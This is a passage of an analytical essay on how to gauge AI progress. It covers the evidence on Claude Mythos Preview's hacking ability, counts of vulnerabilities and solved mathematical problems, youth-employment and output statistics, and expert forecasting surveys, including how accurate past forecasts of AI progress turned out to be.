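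An organisation can respond to AI by hiring more reviewers or rearranging its work, but these changes may take years, and an eight-week trial can't capture them. Researchers could allow for some of this by randomising whole teams instead of individuals, but they would need many more people to get the same precision. They can't randomise an economy. A trial compares people who have AI with people who don't, and a firm that gains an advantage over competitors without AI may lose it once they have the same tool.

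## Counts and statistics from the world outside the laboratory

A trial measures how AI affects a few dozen or a few hundred people under conditions that researchers chose. Elsewhere, companies, governments and volunteers record how many security flaws people report, how many theorems they prove and how many young workers firms hire. If AI systems have become much more capable, some of these figures should change, but other things can change them too. For discoveries, the count is roughly

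recorded discoveries = effort × yield × share disclosed

where effort is the money and time people spend searching, and yield is the number of discoveries per unit of effort. Yield is the term that depends on the AI system's capability, and it also falls as people use up the easy targets.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was too good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", which are flaws that an attacker can use. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for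 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in free usage, so that they could repair their software.

The maintainers of the affected software had already fixed the three flaws that Anthropic described, so those flaws were real. For many of the others, Anthropic published a hash, a short fingerprint of a text that doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it had them in April. A hash can't show how serious a flaw is, what it cost to find or how much people helped find it.

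Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a cybersecurity specialist who did not doubt some of the results but objected that outsiders could not test Mythos. The specialist also said it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what role humans had played. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

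Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described Mythos in April as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He withdraws that line in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* because a model might find serious flaws in every major system without being able to combine enough of them to break in, and iPhones are especially hard to attack. He still defends the general alarm, arguing that the lack of visible disasters is weak evidence against it. Safeguards may be working, attackers may be slow to change their habits, and many break-ins stay secret. Mythos Preview was also available only to selected organisations, so few attackers could have used it, however capable it was.

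### What the British tests measured

Britain's AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview two kinds of test. In the first, which AISI usually uses, the model searches for a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second test, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so it averaged about 18 in the other seven attempts, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The improvement therefore looks modest in typical attempts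 but large in the number of complete attacks, which matters more to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

AISI concludes that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and lacked some common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving at that limit.

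### Seven months ahead of trend

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding a vulnerability in software as a separate skill from exploiting one, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its capability index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The lead is the model's height above the trend line divided by the line's slope, so if the trend rises one point a month, a model seven points above the line is seven months ahead.

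GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI measured both models against the same trend line, so an error in the line would move both estimates together, and the overlap between their intervals doesn't make it likely that the models are equal. Several of the scores came from the developers' own documents, and Anthropic built one of the benchmarks, which is a better reason for caution than the overlap.

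Part of the public disagreement arose because people were discussing two versions of the model. Some testers had used a version from before training was complete, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. People who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 may have been right about the version they saw. Several of the early benchmarks were also close to saturation, while newer ones leave more room for differences between models to show. Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, reports that in a test by researchers at UC Berkeley, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

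The model version also affects how to read AISI's results. In the evaluation above, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, AISI has reported that the April version succeeded in three of ten attempts. A forecaster who cites a test of an unreleased model should check which version was tested.

### More flaws found, or more money spent looking

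Epoch AI could not repeat the exercise for finding vulnerabilities, because every available benchmark for that skill was saturated. Instead, it counted newly recorded vulnerabilities with one of the two highest severity ratings, "High" and "Critical", in the software of 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise began when Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's partners.

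Those figures mean that the count was 2.42 times its old level in April and 3.62 times in May. But the partners had also just received up to $100 million of free usage, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme. If the share of flaws that organisations disclose stays the same, the growth in yield is the growth in the count divided by the growth in effort:

| Growth in effort | Growth in yield, April | Growth in yield, May |
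|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 times | 3.6 times |
| Twofold | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Threefold | 0.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Fourfold | 0.6 times | 0.9 times |

Nobody has published how much the effort grew, so the counts could reflect a much better model, a similar model with a much larger budget, or any mixture of the two. The count rose by half between April and May, although the partners already had Mythos Preview in April, which suggests that ability isn't the whole explanation. Wider use, the delay before organisations record a flaw and the partial first month could all have contributed.

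Effort could also have grown more than the count even if the model were no worse, because each further search of the same software tends to find less. A forecaster who knew the spending would still need to allow for these diminishing returns. The best remedy is to have an old model and a new one search the same software with the same budget.

The Firefox figures come closest to separating the steps. By Wiblin's rough count, Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. In February and March, with Opus 4.6 and new supporting software, they fixed about 65 a month. In April, the system with Mythos Preview found most of a further 271 flaws. Wiblin concludes that the supporting software and the new model both made a large difference. But the first step combined new software with an AI model and help from Anthropic's security team, and nobody has shown that the developers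 searched equally hard in each period.

### The curl result

The curl project maintains a widely used tool for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Project Glasswing, so anything new that Mythos Preview found in it would be a sign of ability that earlier tools lacked.

Mythos Preview's search of curl found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The result could also mean that little was left to find. METR's *Q* (2026), a collection of time series on discoveries, lists 36 curl vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 24 June, compared with nine in all of 2025. If many of the 36 were found after Mythos Preview's search, it missed them, and if most were found before, other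 people and tools were already finding them quickly. Either way, the curl results are not evidence of a leap in the ability to find flaws.

This is only one project, and it is not typical. A model could find few new flaws in code that experts have searched for years and still find many in neglected software. The startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, which also suggests that earlier models were good at this. But recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program.

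Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its gain in finding them is uncertain. Its practical advantage in finding them may come from raising fewer false alarms and rating severity more accurately. A model that can build a working attack can test whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves maintainers time. Maintainers can then confirm and fix more flaws even if the model finds no more than its predecessor did.

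### Counts of attacks

The rise in reported flaws continued after the spring. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which covers a study by Google's threat researchers, public disclosures across all software more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

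Attacks take time to appear in the records. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the median delay between a vulnerability's publication and its first exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. For that half-year, VulnCheck had recorded 45% more new vulnerabilities than in the previous six months but only 10% more exploited ones. By late 2026, the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 figure, and VulnCheck called the exploited share stable at around 1.4%. July was therefore too early to conclude that attackers were hardly benefiting from the extra vulnerabilities.

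Even a clear rise in attacks would not measure how much AI helps attackers. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study published flaws, but defenders' discoveries also give attackers more flaws to exploit. After an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software, attackers were exploiting it within four days of its publication.

It is also unclear how many of the new vulnerabilities AI found. By METR's count, Microsoft published 1,927 vulnerabilities by 11 August, up from 1,243 in all of 2025, but only 26 showed any sign of AI involvement. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers still thinks AI research is behind most of this year's increase. METR's count and Bressers's view could both be right, because the public records have no standard label for AI involvement.

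Where labels do exist, comparisons of severity can mislead. Google rated 39% of likely AI discoveries as low risk, compared with 69% of other discoveries. At curl the pattern was reversed, with 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities that showed a sign of AI involvement being of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Google's researchers attribute most of their result to people pointing AI agents at sensitive systems. The figures may therefore reflect where people looked more than how good AI is at finding serious flaws.

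### Discoveries in mathematics and algorithms

METR's time series, first published in August 2026, show a sharp acceleration in reports of software vulnerabilities. Solutions to mathematical problems had probably accelerated too, although METR found this hard to measure. METR saw no clear acceleration on seven measures of progress in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year.

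METR offers four possible explanations for the difference. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on anything else. AI may be better suited to some fields than others, or the data may be better in the fields that appear to accelerate. AI companies may also be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret, since these help them build better models. If so, the public count of discoveries would stay flat while capability rose, and a forecaster who relied on that count would underestimate how much AI speeds up AI research.

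One of the seven flat series has since improved sharply. It tracks an exponent that describes how fast the theoretical number of steps needed to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) grows with their size, and lower is better. All the improvements since 2010 had reduced the exponent by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713 in 2024. According to thezvi, OpenAI's October release included a result of 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large. The record is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

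The number of papers is a poor measure of the number of discoveries. Monthly submissions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, to the main public preprint archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) checked papers in the archive in June and found no increase in theorems, figures or tables per paper. Output per author had grown, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

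Solved problems are a better unit if someone records when each was solved. On Bloom's list of Erdős problems, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) explains that some of these had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone rediscovered the proof. A chart based on the dates of those changes would therefore overstate how many problems were solved in that period.

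### Thirty-two of the hundred

The strongest count so far came in early December, when *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and 16 times the pace of the previous record year, when four were resolved.

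The ranking removes much of the selection that comes from companies choosing which successes to announce, because they cannot easily influence which problems mathematicians have been writing about for decades. For this to work, the ranking must count only mentions from before the problems were solved, since a solution also makes a problem more popular. The result is too large to be explained by small errors in the ranking.

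Without such a list, a count of solutions can reach almost any total. Over the last weekend of November, volunteers lent their AI agents to a website called Left to Solve, which reported 2,616 solved problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that many of these came from an encyclopedia of number sequences rather than from famous questions. Some of the machine-checked proofs also solved the wrong problem because someone had mistranslated the question into computer code.

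A fixed list of problems can produce a much lower figure. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). This is compatible with djbinder's count, because the problems on the list had stayed unsolved through months of attempts with AI, so the easiest ones were gone, and because OpenAI's October results came from a model stronger than Astra.

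The number of Erdős problems that AI solves depends on spending as well as capability, so forecasters who extrapolate it are forecasting both. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when it used Mythos Preview to look for cryptographic weaknesses, more than 300 times the allowance for an Erdős problem. The recent wave of solutions reflects better models, but also the decision of two rich companies to compete over mathematics. If the companies lose interest, AI could solve fewer problems even as the models continue to improve.

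It can also be unclear whether a person or an AI made a discovery. Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It rejected one solution because an author thought it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. This strict rule suits a forecast of what AI can do alone. djbinder includes results that people reached with heavy help from AI, which suits a forecast of how fast mathematics will advance.

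### Young workers in exposed jobs

Discoveries are recorded soon after they are announced, but changes in employment take longer to appear in the data because firms first have to adopt AI and then decide to hire fewer people. Economists therefore look for early signs among young workers, since they are usually the ones firms are hiring, and compare occupations that AI could greatly affect with other occupations.

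The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employee numbers.

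These results need not conflict. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 100 people a year to replace those who leave. If it hires only 80 one year, hiring falls by 20% but employment falls by only 2%, to 980. A statistician could easily miss that 2% fall among the year's ordinary ups and downs.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI was therefore reducing youth hiring, so a decline in exposed jobs alone is weak evidence of AI's effect. The American and French studies are stronger evidence because they report a difference between groups. But a downturn that hit software companies harder than restaurants would produce the same difference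 even if AI had no effect.

### Output, and why weak signals settle little

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised American output by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to domestic output. He puts the gain at about 0.6% when the effect of the stock market boom is included. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

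Building a data centre adds to output even if it later stands empty, and share prices reflect what investors expect, so neither figure measures what AI can do. Only the productivity evidence bears directly on how useful current systems are, and it is weak.

That weakness has at least two explanations. AI may be able to do only a small share of work, or it may be able to do much more than firms have yet asked of it. The effect is the product of capability and adoption, so two very different worlds can look the same today:

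| | Share of tasks AI can do | Fraction automated so far | Effect today | Effect if the fraction reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest capability | 10% | 40% | 4% | 5% |
| High capability, slow adoption | 40% | 10% | 4% | 20% |

A forecaster who gives the two explanations equal odds should therefore hardly move on seeing weak statistics. Suppose such statistics have a 95% probability if capability is modest and an 80% probability if it is high but adoption is slow. Seeing them raises the probability of modest capability from 50% only to

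0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

Better data on adoption would help, but slow adoption and modest capability would still be hard to tell apart. Firms may be slow to adopt AI because changing their work is expensive, or because they tried it and it did not do the job well enough. A useful test is to follow firms that have already reorganised their work around current models. If they gain little after several years, modest capability becomes a much more likely explanation. For now, forecasters can use the employment and output figures to rule out a large effect so far, which improves a forecast for next year but helps little with one for the next decade.

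## Surveys of expert forecasts and the sources of disagreement

Weak economic statistics can reflect either modest AI capability or slow adoption, so forecasters often ask experts for their own probabilities. The organisers of a forecasting panel decide which kinds of expert they want, list people who qualify, invite a sample and ask everyone the same questions. For a quantity such as economic growth, each person usually gives three numbers: a middle estimate, a low one with a 10% chance that the truth is lower, and a high one with a 10% chance that it is higher. The organisers then report the median answer for each.

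Surveying the same panel of people repeatedly can also show whether they have changed their minds, whereas the results of two separate surveys may differ only because they reached different people.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. They answer monthly surveys over three years, alongside about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

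Of the 76 industry experts who completed the first three surveys, only 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most of the panel probably has no direct knowledge of the leading companies' internal models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected in spring 2026, of when AGI would arrive. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

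These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance that AGI will arrive by 2065, or 60% overall, which puts their even-odds date in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies medians from two questions, but 2050 is still several years too early as the panel's even-odds date.

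The panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had in 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Electricity is an 8 on this scale and agriculture a 9. Because the same people answered both times, changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise.

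The panel's information also goes out of date quickly. The median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed on 11 May.

Two later surveys asked about harms and benefits under different rates of AI progress up to 2030. These are median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

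| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expected average life satisfaction around the world to stay almost flat in both cases.

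The difference between two columns is not an estimate of the effect of faster AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts. For example, someone who thinks AI will advance rapidly only if the world stays peaceful might forecast longer lives under rapid progress partly because of the peace.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists for forecasts with and without assumptions about AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

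It described three possible states of AI capability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks.

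An ability counted only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents read that the scenarios described capability and that adoption might lag. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

These are the economists' median forecasts:

| Outcome | No scenario assumed | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
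|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in the five years to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Workers' share of national income, 2050 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

Growth of 2.5% is barely above the recent average of 2.4%, although these economists think moderate or rapid progress is more likely than not. In their written explanations, they mention the decades that electrification took to raise productivity, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

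Even in the rapid scenario, they predict annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. They expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. The AI professionals' median for growth in this scenario is 5.3%. No group's median is close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible.

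Weighting each scenario's growth forecast by its probability roughly reproduces the overall forecast:

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) ≈ 2.5%

If an economist doubled the probability of rapid progress to 28% and reduced the probabilities of the other two scenarios in proportion, the overall growth forecast would rise only to 2.6%. LEAP's February 2026 survey asked many of the same questions and found a similar pattern. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in Karger and colleagues' study, yet both predicted overall growth of 2.5%.

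### Capability or its effects?

People can disagree about future growth because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect different effects from the same capabilities. Karger and colleagues measured both with a standard rule of statistics. If Y is growth and C is the capability scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|C)] + Var(E[Y|C])

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and E is the average. The first term is the average spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario was coming. The second is the spread that comes from expecting different growth in different scenarios.

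Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into one distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points and therefore a variance of about 2.23. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents had given low and high estimates only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Expected growth in the rapid scenario is about one point higher than in the merged one, and its probability is 14%, so the second term is roughly

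0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12

This is about 5% of the total variance, consistent with the published figure of 5.1%. The other 94.9% would remain even if everyone knew the scenario.

Most of the variance is not disagreement, since each economist is also unsure of their own forecast. Karger and colleagues therefore split each term again:

| Source of variance in growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
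| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4% of the variance. About 98% of that disagreement is about AI's effects, and 2% is about its capability. For every other outcome that Karger and colleagues analysed, at least 96% of the economists' disagreement is about effects.

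It would be wrong to conclude that economists agree about capability. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Their disagreement about the scenarios has little influence on the growth forecasts because they think the scenarios differ little in growth. In the decomposition,

disagreement about capability = Var(p) × d²

where p is each person's probability of rapid progress and d is the extra growth that the group as a whole expects from it. The published shares imply that p has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With d at one point, the result is about 0.007, or 0.3% of the total variance. If the same economists expected rapid progress to add ten points of growth, it would be about 0.7, and capability would account for roughly two-thirds of their disagreement.

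This may explain why another economist, Cunningham, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, arguing that people disagree mainly about future AI capabilities and largely agree about the economics. That could be true of a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, but Karger and colleagues surveyed few such people. They also capped growth at 10% in this analysis to keep extreme answers from dominating the variance, and the cap reduced the influence of the people for whom capability matters most.

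The scenarios are another weakness because two economists may both assume rapid progress but imagine different machines, for example if one expects much better robots. The decomposition would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about capability, though their growth forecasts differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that separating them would add one or two percentage points to capability's 0.3% share.

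### What better measurement would be worth

Even if these economists knew for certain which 2030 scenario would occur, the standard deviation of the growth forecast would fall by less than 3% on average. Better measurements of today's systems would give them much less information than that. Learning that the rapid scenario will occur would make them less certain about growth, because the standard deviation in that scenario is 1.98 points, compared with 1.49 overall. They would learn more from data on what firms gain after adopting AI.

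Someone who expects rapid progress to transform the economy should value capability measurements much more, because d is large for them. The measurements also matter more for security, because the LEAP experts' probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. That difference is large enough to change how much a government should spend on protection.

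### Earlier attempts to find the cause of disagreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to see whether discussion would bring forecasters closer to agreement. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks in four stages of deliberation (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the longer-term risk. Neither group moved far towards the other. They expected that learning the answer to one of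 the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

Some of the disagreement must therefore have come from beliefs that no measurement before 2030 was likely to settle. This project concerned catastrophe and the economists' study concerned growth, but both suggest that people can agree on a test result and still disagree about what it implies.

### Two readings of the same progress

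The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Ege Erdil have both followed the recent advances closely. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026, Patel announced a change of mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

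In a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds in a 2024 paper of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Erdil and Patel therefore seem to differ mainly over when that capability will arrive, while Erdil and the median economist also differ over how it would affect growth. A better measure of AI's ability to do research could help settle the disagreement over timing but would do little to settle the one over growth.

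Erdil gives the later of the two dates in this debate, but his date for full automation is still well before LEAP's median for AGI, which is a less demanding milestone. The LEAP panel answered in the spring, before the wave of mathematical results, so a forecaster should not treat its median as the current view of informed people.

### Who answers, and what they are answering

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, a response rate of 3%. They removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and continent changed the results little, but it cannot correct for unrecorded traits, such as a strong interest in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary for general readers,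 calls the participants "leading economists". Only two of the 69 came from the sampling group for well-known economists, though more than a third had published in one of the field's top five journals.

The wording of a question can also change what an answer means. LEAP's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" would answer 23%, yet give "rapid" no chance of being the most popular choice. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after forum readers, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the mistake.

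Respondents also favour round numbers. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' study gave exactly 10% to rapid progress and 50% to moderate progress. Rounding may explain part of the difference between this 10% and the 20% in LEAP's survey, since people who believe 14% or 16% have to choose between neighbouring round figures. Rounding has a larger effect on estimates for rare events. If "1%" stands for any belief between 0.5% and 1.5%, and "5%" for any between 3% and 7%, then the fivefold increase in catastrophe risk could be anything from twofold to fourteenfold.

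An organiser's summary of the results can also leave out important information. In February 2026 the institute published a post saying superforecasters were the group "most bullish" about AI forecasting. Their median date for AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, was 2028, two years before the experts' date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticised the post for leaving out their reasons. Many superforecasters expected AI to reach the score early partly because of the test's design. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions favoured systems with quick access to data, and developers could enter so many systems that one might pass by luck.

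Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare them with AI. But the institute's full report contained the same caveats, which supports the complaint. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters had matched or beaten the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions by November. Still, a reader who saw only the 2028 date would not have known that many of the forecasters who predicted it thought the milestone would mean little.

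## How past forecasts of AI have scored

Nobody can score LEAP's forecasts for 2030 or 2050 yet, but other AI forecasts have reached their target dates. A forecast can miss because the forecaster was wrong about what AI could already do or how fast it would improve. A forecaster who was right about both can still miss if the question, as written, measured something else. Better measurement of current systems would directly fix only mistakes about what AI can already do.

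### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. They covered renewable energy and weapons as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

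On AI, both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters especially. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
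| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters were also closer on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. They had expected less change than the experts in each case, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI. The two groups' equal overall accuracy therefore depends partly on the mix of questions, and a tournament with more questions on AI might have put the experts ahead.

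Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

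### The survey of 2025

At the end of 2024, a project called AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI counts 421 participants, while the leaderboard in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413. Most were early in their careers and had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far from a representative sample of experts.

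| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

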